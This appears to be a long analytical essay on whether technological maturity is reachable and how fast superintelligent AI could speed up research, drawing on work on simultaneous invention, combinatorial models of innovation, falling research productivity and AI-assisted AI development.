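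Much of Barnett and colleagues' evidence is of the kind described above. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency, a concept of zero and cities on a rectangular grid. Barnett and colleagues also explain why some restrictions on technology succeed. A country can give up nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectricity do nearly the same job, but nuclear weapons have no close substitute, so many countries acquired them. They conclude from this evidence that machines will inevitably replace human labour completely and that people should welcome it.

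*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) distinguishes strong forecasts of this kind, which treat a radical transformation as inevitable, from weak ones, which treat it as likely. It puts Bostrom in the weak group because his expectations are conditional on continued progress and on superintelligence being feasible. The completion conjecture is also weaker than the view Barnett and colleagues defend, since it does not require different histories to produce inventions in the same order or by the same methods.

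One objection to Mechanize's view is that small causes can have enormous effects. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was false. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might have started a nuclear war. This example is a good reason to doubt that the future of civilization is fixed. But a nuclear war would have affected technology mainly by stopping or delaying research, and the completion conjecture applies only if research continues.

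An invention's effect also depends on its social context. Chinese printers had movable type about four centuries before Gutenberg, but it was much less convenient for a script with thousands of characters than for the Latin alphabet, so it had a much smaller effect in China. Chinese printers could still produce books in large numbers by carving whole pages into wooden blocks.

The Cosmos Institute replies to Mechanize that people have steered technology before and may be able to do so again. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit adds that humanity may become better coordinated, and that a civilization able to act intentionally could choose its technological path. His objection is especially relevant to a world with a superintelligence. In the past, when one inventor missed something, another who thought differently might find it, but a million copies of a single system might all miss the same thing.

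### Different devices, same capabilities

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, an essay that draws on many of his reviews, Clancy concludes that path dependence is probably strong and that policy can greatly affect the timing, order and details of technologies. But he expects the major technological paradigms to appear eventually in some form, partly because people can discover the same regularities in nature by many routes.

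The evidence roughly supports this, and it weakens Bostrom's argument much less than it may seem to. Nearly all the clear examples of contingency concern which device people used, how they arrived at it, or when. The film camera is a typical example. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes how the revolver probably influenced it, by way of a rifle-shaped camera that Étienne-Jules Marey used to photograph birds in flight. Without revolvers, the first film cameras might have looked quite different, but several other inventors were also trying to record movement.

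Accidental discoveries are a harder test, because they seem to depend most on luck. Alexander Fleming found penicillin in 1928 after a mould contaminated one of his dishes. If the dish had stayed clean, doctors might not have had penicillin for decades. But German chemists were already testing dyes against bacteria, which led to the first sulfa drug in the 1930s. In 1939, René Dubos found an antibiotic by deliberately searching soil microbes. The ability to treat bacterial infections did not depend on Fleming's luck, though many more people might have died before doctors had a drug as good as penicillin.

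Contingency can also look greater than it is because most examples of lock-in concern adoption rather than invention. On his blog The Technium, Kelly separates the claim that somebody will eventually make a thing from the claim that people will widely use it. The completion conjecture requires only something like the first claim. The two claims are still partly linked, because a design that nobody buys gets little further development.

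The historical record is also far too short to show that Bostrom is right. Most of the good evidence covers a few centuries, and the comparison between continents mainly covers early technologies such as pottery and sewing. These were probably easy to find, and there may be far fewer ways to halt ageing. Convergence on early technologies is therefore weak evidence that different civilizations would all find a way to halt ageing.

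The Inca's lack of writing may be the closest historical counterexample. They governed perhaps ten million people without any known script for recording speech, more than 4,000 years after writing first appeared in Mesopotamia. But they kept records on knotted cords, which scholars still can't fully read, and the Spanish conquest ended their independent development. A clear counterexample would be a civilization that had done research for 10,000 years, understood chemistry and cells better than we do, and had always wanted to prevent deaths from infection, but had found no drug, vaccine or other way to do so. Its history would have kept it from a capability that we reached within a century of learning that germs cause disease.

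## Checking whether the set of possible inventions is fixed in advance

Simultaneous invention shows that different people often find the same thing, but not that a complete list of possible inventions existed before anyone started looking. Some theorists deny that such a list exists. They think each invention makes others possible, so in Bostrom's analogy of pouring sand into a box, the box gets bigger as people pour. If they are right, a civilization might do research forever without coming near technological maturity, however fast a superintelligence worked.

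### Inventions as combinations of earlier inventions

The economist Brian Arthur argued in his 2009 book *The Nature of Technology* that inventors make new technologies by combining existing ones. A jet engine combines a compressor, a burner and a turbine, all of which engineers had already used in other machines. The jet engine can then become part of an airliner. Discoveries about nature also give inventors new things to combine, as the discovery of X-rays did in medicine.

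Arthur and Wolfgang Polak simulated this process with electronic logic circuits. Their program started with one simple circuit, joined circuits at random, and kept any combination that met a goal on a list. It eventually produced a circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers. A blind search would have had almost no chance of finding that circuit, because circuits with that many inputs and outputs can compute about 10^177,554 different functions. When Arthur and Polak removed the simpler goals from the list, the complicated circuits stopped appearing, because the program no longer had partial successes to build on.

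The economist Martin Weitzman based a model of economic growth on the same idea in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). He compared research to plant breeding, in which an agricultural station crosses existing varieties to get new ones. The number of possible crosses increases much faster than the number of varieties, so the station soon has far more candidates than it can grow.

To see how quickly this happens, suppose a civilization has 1,000 basic components and a million laboratories that each test one combination a day. The last column gives the time needed if every laboratory worked a million times faster.

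| Components combined | Possible combinations | Time to test them all | Time at a million times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | Half a day | 0.04 seconds |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10⁸ | 166 days | 14 seconds |
| 5 | 8.3 × 10¹² | 22,600 years | 8 days |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 7 × 10¹⁴ years | 720 million years |

A millionfold increase in speed makes it practical to test every combination of five components, but not every combination of ten, and most machines have far more than ten parts. The same parts can also be arranged in many ways, which adds more candidates. No intellect could test them all, so reaching technological maturity would require theories that rule out nearly all the candidates without testing them.

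Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by the ability to generate new ideas than by the ability to process them into usable form. This partly supports Bostrom's premise that inventive thinking is the main limit on research, since choosing which combinations to try is a form of thinking. But processing an idea also includes building and testing it. A plant breeder with an excellent theory can choose the best parents for a cross but still has to wait for the plants to grow.

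### The adjacent possible and its equation

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for the things that can be made in one step from what already exists. He first applied the idea to chemistry, where it means the molecules one reaction away from those already present. An app for ordering taxis became part of the adjacent possible once people had smartphones with satellite positioning. The app then put other things within reach, such as food delivery by the same drivers.

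Physicists usually start with a fixed space of possibilities and calculate how a system moves through it. *Biocosmology* (2022) presents Kauffman's theory as an alternative to that approach for living things, because the space itself grows. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, write the growth as

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ(1 − μ) + Σ αᵢ C(Mₜ, i), with i running from 2 to Mₜ

Here Mₜ is the number of different objects that exist at step t, and μ is the fraction of them that disappears at each step through extinction or obsolescence. C(Mₜ, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects out of Mₜ, and αᵢ is the fraction of those combinations that yield a new object. The αᵢ normally get smaller as i rises, because combining many objects is harder than combining a few.

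In the simplest case nothing disappears and every combination works, so μ is 0 and every αᵢ is 1. Two objects make one pair, which gives three objects. Three objects make three pairs and one triple, so the total rises to seven. Seven objects make 120 combinations, which brings the total to 127. The next total is 2¹²⁷ − 1, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and the one after that is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

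This version counts some objects repeatedly, because the same two parts produce the same pair at every step. Removing the repeats hardly slows the growth, and the totals become 2, 3, 6, 59 and about 6 × 10¹⁷.

With more realistic values, few new objects appear for a long time before the explosion. Starting from two objects, the explosion takes 85 steps if only one combination in a hundred works, and 7,800 if only one in ten thousand does. It still comes because each new object can replace a part in any earlier combination, which at least doubles the number of combinations available. The wait for the next object therefore at least halves each time. If the first new object takes 100 steps, the second takes at most 50 and the third at most 25, so the waits never add up to more than 200.

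Kauffman claims in *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) that the equation roughly describes the past 2.5 million years of human technology. Even if it does, it can't describe the future for long, because making objects takes matter and no civilization could make 2^(10³⁸) of anything. Cortês and colleagues suggest that a limited number of inventors might slow the later stages, but they leave that version of the equation for future work. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) mentions related models in which the ageing of older elements prevents the explosion in some cases.

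The equation also gives every object the same weight. A slightly better mop adds one to M, just as the first vaccine does. M could therefore grow explosively while a civilization gained very little control over nature.

### Uses that nobody can list beforehand

In *The World Is Not a Theorem* (2021), Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli argue for a stronger claim, that nobody can list the possible uses of a thing in advance, even in principle. They apply this mainly to evolution. For example, biologists believe that the swim bladder, which helps a fish keep its depth, evolved from a lung that had taken in water. They say that technology also has this property.

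Kauffman and Roli's best example is a screwdriver. A person can use it to turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door shut or, by tying it to a stick, spear a fish. She could also rent out the spear for 5 percent of the catch. People in 1265 could not have used a screwdriver to short-circuit an electrical connection, and nobody knows what uses people will find for one over the next thousand years. Kauffman and Roli conclude that the number of uses is "indefinite", meaning that it is neither a particular number nor infinite.

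They add that one use of an object can't be deduced from another. Someone who knows that an engine block makes a good paperweight can't deduce from this that its corners can crack coconuts. They infer that set theory doesn't apply to new uses, and neither does any mathematics based on it, including probability. If so, a forecaster couldn't even say how likely an unforeseen use was.

When a reviewer asked whether this was a limit on what people can know or on what there is to know, Kauffman and Roli answered that it was "ontological", meaning that it concerns reality itself. Their argument doesn't establish this. They reason that the set of uses doesn't exist because nobody can prove which uses belong to it, but being unable to list a set's members is weak evidence that the set doesn't exist. For example, nobody has proved whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, so nobody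 knows whether the set of exceptions is empty, but mathematicians still treat it as an ordinary set.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with Kauffman's equation. Kauffman and Roli say that combinatorics cannot describe new uses, but the equation is itself combinatorial. Kauffman could reply that it counts objects rather than uses. But an invention is valuable only because of its uses, so the equation then could not predict how many valuable inventions there will be.

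The weaker claim, that people can't foresee most uses, is convincing, but it is little reason to doubt that there is a ceiling. A screwdriver may have indefinitely many uses, but its shaft can't withstand more twisting force than the steel allows in any of them.

### Diamond's objections to the theory

In *Explaining Technology* (2023), Roger Koppl, Kauffman and others used the equation to explain why living standards hardly changed for millennia and then rose steeply after about 1800, and they called the Industrial Revolution inevitable. The economist Arthur Diamond criticizes this version of the theory in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps* (2026).

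Diamond objects that the model's parameters were chosen to fit the curve. In the model, only 6 in 10,000 plausible combinations become valuable new goods in any one period, and nobody combines more than four goods at a time. The limit of four keeps the simulated numbers from exploding too early, but Diamond points out that even a pencil has five main components: wood, paint, graphite, a metal band and a rubber. He is right that a good fit is poor evidence for a model whose parameters were chosen to produce it.

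Diamond also questions whether knowledge can be measured by counting kinds of goods, which is how Koppl and colleagues measure it. Henry Ford's assembly line was new knowledge that produced huge numbers of nearly identical cars. The iPhone replaced Diamond's basic phone, music player and camera, so he could do more with fewer kinds of device. These examples also count against using M to measure technological maturity, since maturity concerns what people can do.

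If waiting times keep halving, invention should always accelerate, but Diamond cites several economists and other observers who think it has slowed in recent decades. He also notes that people sometimes lose useful technologies. Tasmanians stopped being able to build boats after rising seas cut them off from Australia, and medieval Europeans could no longer make concrete as good as the Romans'. Arthur and Polak's simulation produced bursts of invention between quiet periods, which resembles this record more than endless acceleration does.

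Diamond mainly objects that the theory leaves out people who aim at things far beyond the adjacent possible. The physicist Leo Szilard, influenced by an H. G. Wells novel about atomic energy, worked out in 1933 how a nuclear chain reaction could release energy. He didn't know of any element that would sustain one, but in his 1934 patent application he suggested that beryllium probably would. In 1942 he and Enrico Fermi achieved a chain reaction with uranium.

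This is a good objection to Koppl and colleagues' remark that combinations outside the adjacent possible are generally unimaginable. It is much weaker against the idea that people can build only from what they have, because inventors may aim far beyond existing technology and still have to construct each missing part. Szilard imagined the reactor early, but he couldn't build it until other scientists had discovered fission and industry had produced enough pure graphite and uranium.

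The distinction supports Bostrom's view. His examples of mature technology, such as self-replicating probes, are all far outside the present adjacent possible, but engineers can describe them and calculate some of their limits. They can therefore know at least part of the end state in advance, even if they can't know the route to it.

### Deutsch on unlimited knowledge

The physicist David Deutsch makes the most ambitious case for endless progress in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people with the right knowledge can achieve any physical transformation that the laws of nature do not forbid. He reasons that if a permitted transformation stayed out of reach whatever people knew, some regularity in nature would have to explain why, and that regularity would itself be a law forbidding it.

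So far this resembles Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, although Deutsch does not claim that people will inevitably create the knowledge they need. But he doesn't expect them ever to finish, because all our theories contain errors and solving one problem reveals others, often more interesting ones. He thinks people will always be at the beginning of an infinite process, however much they learn.

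Deutsch may be right that knowledge can grow forever but wrong that control over nature can. Mathematicians could keep proving new theorems forever while electric motors remained 95 percent efficient. Better physics could also reveal capabilities that nobody now suspects, as it did with nuclear power. That would raise people's estimate of the feasible maximum but not the maximum itself, which stays fixed if the true laws of nature do not change.

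Limits on physical storage may also limit knowledge. A memory of N bits has only 2^N possible states, so a civilization with finite storage would eventually have to repeat itself or forget old discoveries to make room for new ones. Its knowledge could grow without bound only if it could keep adding storage forever, and cosmologists have not settled whether the universe allows that.

### Three meanings of "open-ended"

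People who call technology open-ended may mean that there are infinitely many possible inventions, that nobody can list them in advance, or that the useful ones never run out. The third claim implies the first, but an infinite set of inventions could include only finitely many useful ones. The three claims have very different consequences for technological maturity.

A set can be infinite even though only a small, finite part of it is useful. The decimal expansion of π never ends, but about 40 digits are enough to calculate the circumference of the observable universe to within the width of an atom, so engineers have almost no use for more. Similarly, there could be infinitely many possible engines but only a few thousand differences between them that matter to anyone.

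A set can also be impossible to list beforehand and still be finite. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible proteins with 100 amino acids, which is a finite number but too many for anyone to check which would be good medicines. Researchers might still find every important medicine one at a time, though without a list it would be hard for them to know that they had finished.

Only the claim that useful inventions never run out directly challenges the idea of technological maturity, and even that claim rules out maturity only if there are always large improvements still to come. Suppose that each new design of a machine removes half the remaining waste. If the original design wastes 50 percent of its energy, the tenth improvement brings the waste down to about 0.05 percent. Useful improvements continue forever, but after ten the machine is as close to perfect as most people could want.

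Computer science has an example of improvement without end. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. For any program that solves such a problem, another is enormously faster on all but finitely many inputs. But Blum constructed these problems for the proof, and the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length. A computer with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so for any fixed set of tasks, at least one of those programs must be as good as any other.

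### Ceilings that do not depend on a list

Blum's theorem illustrates a general reply to the open-endedness argument. Even if there are endless possible designs, finite matter and energy limit how well any of them can perform. For example, Landauer's bound sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit on any computer, including those nobody has thought of, so an engineer can know this limit without listing every possible computer.

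A critic can reply that engineers can calculate limits only for quantities they have thought to measure. A scholar listing the important capabilities in 1265 could not have included sending a message by radio or editing a gene, because nobody knew that radio waves or genes existed. If new kinds of capability keep appearing, a civilization could be near the limit on everything it measures and still have great discoveries ahead.

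This is the best version of the objection, and it is a good reason to doubt any supposedly complete list of mature capabilities, but it doesn't show that there is no maximum. Controlling nature means being able to bring about chosen physical states, and a finite region with finite energy has only finitely many distinguishable states. A civilization that could bring about any of these states that physics permits would have no further kind of control over that region to discover. Defining this maximum doesn't require naming each state, although nobody knows how to measure how close a civilization has come to it.

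The growth argument for a ceiling supports the same conclusion, because it is based on the number of atoms and doesn't depend on which inventions people make. People can keep inventing new things under such a ceiling while the returns flatten. Hanson expects this and predicts that each new discovery will have billions of close substitutes.

Defining maturity by basic capabilities also removes much of the difficulty, because new devices often provide a capability that people already have. A civilization that can cure every infection gains little from another antibiotic. But the definition doesn't help when the capability is new, as when genetic engineers put a bacterium's gene into a maize plant, which plant breeders couldn't do.

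An endless supply of large improvements seems unlikely for a civilization with fixed resources. It is harder to rule out for a civilization that keeps acquiring more matter and energy, but then the added resources may account for most of the improvement.

### Ćirković's map of technologies

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, takes almost the opposite view to Kauffman and Roli. Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, meaning a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it. Ćirković proposes mapping the "tech tree", a term from strategy games for a chart of which inventions lead to which others, so that people can identify such technologies in advance and avoid inventing them.

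Ćirković claims that technology "must always be mappable", unlike the arts or highly abstract sciences. Even a brilliant idea from a lone engineer has to go through development, testing and improvement, and engineers can usually justify each step in terms of technologies they already have. He compares the map to a car mechanic's mental picture of an engine. The mechanic doesn't know every part's specification, but she knows how the main groups of parts depend on each other and which are likely to fail.

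The analogy assumes much of what he needs to show. A mechanic works on a car that somebody has already designed and built, and the manufacturer has documents covering every part, but nobody has documentation for technologies that don't exist yet. It is also much easier to explain the steps that led to an invention than to predict them.

The map would require at least three assumptions. First, the possible technologies and their prerequisites would have to be fixed before anyone developed them. Second, people would have to be able to discover the prerequisites without doing most of the research. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict future knowledge in detail, since anyone who could would already have it. Third, people would have to be able to list each technology's uses, because a technology is dangerous only in some of them. Kauffman and Roli say nobody can make such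 a list.

Ćirković answers the objection that the mapping problem is too complex by pointing out that people have often been wrong about what is impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, and Orville Wright thought no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković admits that such cases do not show that mapping is possible, but he concludes that the burden of proof is on the sceptic. That seems unfair, because a person who proposes a complete map should give some reason to think it can be complete, and these mistakes provide very little.

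A partial map is much more plausible than a complete one, and it might be enough for Ćirković's purpose. Exploratory engineers can already identify some distant capabilities, and he would allow the map to include probabilities. Governments could use such a map to decide which research to watch, but they could not infer that a blank area was safe.

### What an open set does to the five premises

All five premises of Bostrom's argument can still be true if the set of possible inventions is infinite. The ceiling is on performance, so a civilization can approach it without making every device.

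If nobody can list the set beforehand, the premises about the ceiling and about research approaching it can also hold, but the argument depends more heavily on a superintelligence's ability to shorten the physical steps. It could not plan the whole route at the start, because it would discover some possible inventions only after building earlier ones. Suppose the route has 300 stages that must be completed in sequence. It would take 50 years if each stage took two months to build and test, and 600 years if each took two years. Faster thinking between stages would hardly change either figure.

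If large useful improvements never run out, the premise that obtainable capabilities have a ceiling is false, and so is the premise that long research brings a civilization close to it. The other three premises, about the pace of research, could still be true. If they are, inventions that had seemed millennia away would arrive close together, and equally large ones would always remain to be made.

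## Estimating how fast a superintelligence could do research

A superintelligence could do centuries' worth of research in a few years only if it added a great deal of research effort and that effort still led to progress. Bostrom has concentrated on the effort. Economists have studied how much progress researchers make per unit of effort, and they find that it has been falling for decades.

### Faster thought, more copies and better ideas

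The millionfold speed advantage that Bostrom supposes for artificial neurons is relative to a single brain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the world has roughly ten million researchers. One scientist who thought a million times faster than her colleagues would therefore add only about 10 percent to the world's research effort. Increasing that effort a thousandfold would take about 10,000 such scientists, or ten billion working at ordinary speed.

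There is also a tradeoff between speed and the number of copies, because running one mind twice as fast takes roughly as much computing power as running two copies. Copies are useful when researchers can divide a problem between them, but speed helps even when each step depends on the one before, as in a long proof.

Better ideas are much harder to convert into an equivalent number of researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the best researchers in some fields achieve hundreds of times as much as their colleagues, despite similar brain sizes and years of schooling. An AI might surpass the best of them, partly because it could spend the equivalent of a million years studying an area of mathematics discovered five years ago. There may also be problems that no number of weaker minds could solve, just as no number of chimpanzees could work out orbital mechanics.

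However, identical copies of an AI may speed up research less than the same number of different researchers would. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks copies of today's AI models are much less diverse than a human team of the same size, but that developers should eventually be able to make them more diverse.

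### Ideas are getting harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split technological progress into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers gives an estimate of the number of researchers. The measure of growth depends on the field. For computer chips it is the number of transistors that fit in a given area, and for the whole economy it is total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital.

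Chip density has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. In the US economy, the effective number of researchers grew about 4.3 percent a year between the 1930s and the 2000s, a more than twentyfold increase, but productivity grew no faster at the end of that period than at the beginning. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in crop yields, in medicine and within individual firms.

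Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, questions whether proportional growth is the right benchmark. The objection is reasonable for chips. A doubling today adds far more transistors than a doubling in 1971 did, so the number each researcher adds has risen more than 100,000-fold. But the objection doesn't hold for the economy as a whole. Productivity there roughly tripled while the number of researchers rose more than twentyfold, so even the absolute gain per researcher fell to about an eighth of its earlier level.

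Progress can continue even as research productivity falls. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the paper, argues that readers outside economics have often misunderstood this. Growth has stayed fairly steady because societies kept adding researchers. A superintelligence could in effect add far more researchers than any society has, but it would face the same decline in productivity.

### What a sudden jump in effort would achieve

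Economists usually describe this decline with a model in which technology, A, grows at a rate proportional to research effort, R, and to A^(−β):

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × R × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, each doubling of technology makes the next 1 percent of growth eight times as hard. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at about 3.1 for the US economy.

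Suppose technology is growing at a rate g₀ when research effort suddenly becomes F times as large and then stays at that level. Writing x for A/A₀, the level of technology relative to its starting point, the model becomes

dx/dt = g₀ × F × x^(1−β)

Moving the x terms to one side and integrating from x = 1 gives (x^β − 1)/β = g₀Ft, and therefore

A/A₀ = (1 + β × g₀ × F × t)^(1/β)

The examples below use round numbers, not published estimates. Let g₀ be 1 percent a year, β be 3 and t be 10 years. If effort rises a thousandfold, technology improves by a factor of 301^(1/3), or 6.7. At the old rate of 1 percent a year, that would have taken about 190 years. If effort rises a millionfold, technology improves 67-fold, which would have taken about 420 years at the old rate.

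The result depends heavily on β, which nobody knows precisely.

| β | Years of progress in a decade, effort × 1,000 | Years of progress in a decade, effort × 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ideas get no harder) | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 1 | 462 | 1,151 |
| 2 | 265 | 610 |
| 3 | 190 | 420 |
| 5 | 124 | 262 |

If ideas got no harder to find, a thousandfold increase in research effort would produce 10,000 years of progress in a decade, much as Bostrom's language suggests. If they get harder to find at the rate β = 3, the same increase produces less than 200 years of progress, and each further tenfold increase in effort adds only about 77 years of progress.

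These figures may understate the telescoping, because they assume that human researchers would have sustained 1 percent growth on their own. With β at 3, that would require increasing their effort by 3 percent every year. After a thousand years, there would have to be about seven trillion times as many researchers as now, which is impossible on one planet. It is more realistic to assume that over millennia human effort would level off, or even shrink, as Hanson expects it to when the population falls.

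In the formula, effort and time appear only as the product F × t. If human effort stayed constant, a superintelligence that supplied a thousand times as much effort would therefore achieve in five years what people would achieve in 5,000, whatever the value of β. H, the time human researchers would need to reach maturity, would be a thousand times S, the time the superintelligence would need. So falling research productivity greatly reduces how much a superintelligence would invent in a decade, but it slows human researchers just as much.

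Duplicated work would reduce the speedup. Researchers who work at the same time sometimes make the same discovery, so doubling their number may not double the rate of progress. A common assumption is that the speed of research is proportional to effort raised to the power of 0.75. Under that assumption, a thousandfold increase in effort speeds up research by a factor of 178, so work that would take 5,000 years at a constant human level of effort would take 28 years.

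### When effort keeps growing

A superintelligence would probably not stop at one jump. Its owners could build more computers, and it could find ways to run more copies on each of them. If effort starts at F times the old level and then grows at a continuous rate n, the formula becomes

A/A₀ = (1 + β × g₀ × F × (e^(nt) − 1)/n)^(1/β)

Suppose effort starts at today's level (F = 1) and grows fivefold every year. With β at 3 and g₀ at 1 percent, the first decade brings about 400 years of progress at the old rate, or about 920 years if effort grows 25-fold every year. Technology eventually grows at the rate n/β, which in the fivefold case is 54 percent a year, or 54 times the old rate. Progress continues at that pace as long as effort keeps growing fivefold a year, whereas after a single jump in effort it slows down almost at once.

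### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a model of this kind to argue that AI would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years, even without a superintelligence. That period starts when AI systems together contribute as much to research as all human researchers, which they think is likely to happen within two decades.

They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, it would take to make the same contribution. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the work developers get from a given amount of computing power grows about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would increase AI research effort 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4 percent a year.

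In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, such growth does not last, because developers can no longer scale up training, AI does not speed up its own improvement, and the other trends slow down. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require a 600-fold increase in total research effort, and that the conservative scenario would produce more than three centuries of progress in that time.

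They calculate as if research were pure thought, but they accept that experiments and equipment would slow it down, so they raise the required increase from about a thousandfold to 10,000-fold. The conservative scenario reaches a thousand times that. Even if effort grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, it would still reach nearly 10,000 times its starting level in a decade.

That margin is wide only if the researchers they are counting can do research. One piece of evidence for the tenfold trend is that the price of matching GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, on a general knowledge test fell 500-fold in less than three years. But a model that answers exam questions for almost nothing adds no researchers if it can't carry out a project. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that benchmark results can differ from real-world performance, which is why their estimate begins at parity with human researchers.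 From then on, though, they assume that AI research effort will grow about as fast as efficiency on known tasks did before.

Even if they are right, a century of progress would fall far short of technological maturity, since Bostrom's claim is about inventions that seemed millennia away. Their result does support his premise that machines could do vastly more inventive thinking than humanity does, and it requires only ordinary human ability multiplied many times over.

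### Whether the extra researchers could all be useful at once

In the growth model, technology can advance arbitrarily fast given enough researchers. Trammell thinks this is implausible. He imagines engineers trying to raise the productivity of a robot factory. No matter how many of today's engineers joined the team, they wouldn't double it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and repeat the process. Yet with β at 3 and g₀ at 1 percent, the formula above implies that a 12-million-fold increase in effort would double the technology of the whole economy in ten minutes.

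Trammell proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or "parallelization technology", his term for the means of dividing up their work and combining the results. One example would be an accurate simulator of the robot factory, which many teams could use to test changes at the same time. Another would be software that coordinates large groups of AI agents.

What happens next depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps pace with the number of AI researchers, the usual models hold. If it improves more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but later. If it is slower still, automated research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which case is closest to the truth. Trammell still expects automation to produce a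 technological explosion, and mainly objects to forecasts of its timing.

His criticism applies most strongly to copies. A faster mind does not need to divide up its work to go faster, and a better one may need fewer attempts. But AI research itself also needs computers for experiments, and thinking cannot fully replace them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula that economists use for such cases. If computing power and researchers count equally, it is

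pace = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where C is computing power and L is the number of researchers, each relative to today's level. When ρ is negative, neither can fully replace the other. If C stays at 1 while L grows without limit, the second term disappears and the pace approaches (½)^(1/ρ). With ρ at −0.2, that is 32, so even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up AI software progress only about thirtyfold.

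The limit depends heavily on ρ, rising from fourfold if ρ is −0.5 to about a thousandfold if ρ is −0.1. Nobody has observed a laboratory with a million times as many researchers per computer as today's, so applying the formula to one is a guess. The formula gives good reason to doubt that a millionfold increase in thinking would produce a millionfold increase in research, but it is weak evidence for any particular limit.

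### No date for maturity

In the growth model, technology improves forever, though more and more slowly. The model can therefore be used to estimate how much progress a superintelligence would compress into a decade, but not when it would reach technological maturity. Estimating that would also require knowing how far current technology is from the maximum.

Suppose that productivity could rise to at most some multiple of its present level, and that research followed the model until productivity reached that limit. With β at 3 and g₀ at 1 percent, the time needed would be as follows.

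| Maximum productivity relative to today | Effort jumps to 1,000 times today's | Effort jumps to 1,000,000 times today's | Effort grows fivefold every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 33 years | 12 days | 7 years |
| 100 times | 33,000 years | 33 years | 11 years |
| 1,000 times | 33 million years | 33,000 years | 15 years |

If research effort jumps once and then stays constant, a tenfold higher maximum productivity takes a thousand times as long to reach. Maturity could then take decades if productivity can rise a hundredfold, or tens of thousands of years if it can rise a thousandfold. If effort keeps growing fivefold a year, the same difference adds only four years. But in the bottom row, effort would have to reach about 50 billion times today's level, and each AI researcher needs hardware and electricity. How long effort can keep multiplying is therefore at least as important as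 the size of the first jump.

The 12-day figure is not a serious forecast, since most experiments take longer than that, and so does building any factory. Research would probably also slow down more near the maximum than the model implies, because few improvements would be left to find.

The model also leaves out the possibility that a superintelligence would have better ideas. It counts a superintelligence as a number of human researchers, and β describes how quickly ideas have become harder for people to find. A superintelligence might find the same ideas much easier. If that reduced β from 3 to 1, a thousandfold increase in effort would bring 462 years of progress in a decade instead of 190. There is no historical evidence about how large this effect would be, because only humans have done science.

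### What AI now adds to AI research

AI systems already help to develop their successors, which gives researchers something to measure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper from September 2026, ask whether this help is enough to make progress in AI accelerate without any growth in computing power or human labour. In their basic model, it is enough if

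(return to research) × (research effort gained from better AI) × (AI capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

They estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms and the inputs to AI research have both roughly tripled each year, which makes the return to research about 1. This corresponds to a β of about 1 in the growth model, compared with about 3 for the whole economy. For the last term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score, and get about 6.5. The middle term would then have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

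Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09. The gain would have had to be about ninefold to reach the threshold.

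Even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, because it is based on the engineers' own impressions. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be only about 4 percent per point. But these figures are averages over a period when the help was increasing, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. When Anthropic compared decisions about what to do next in a research project, its Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.

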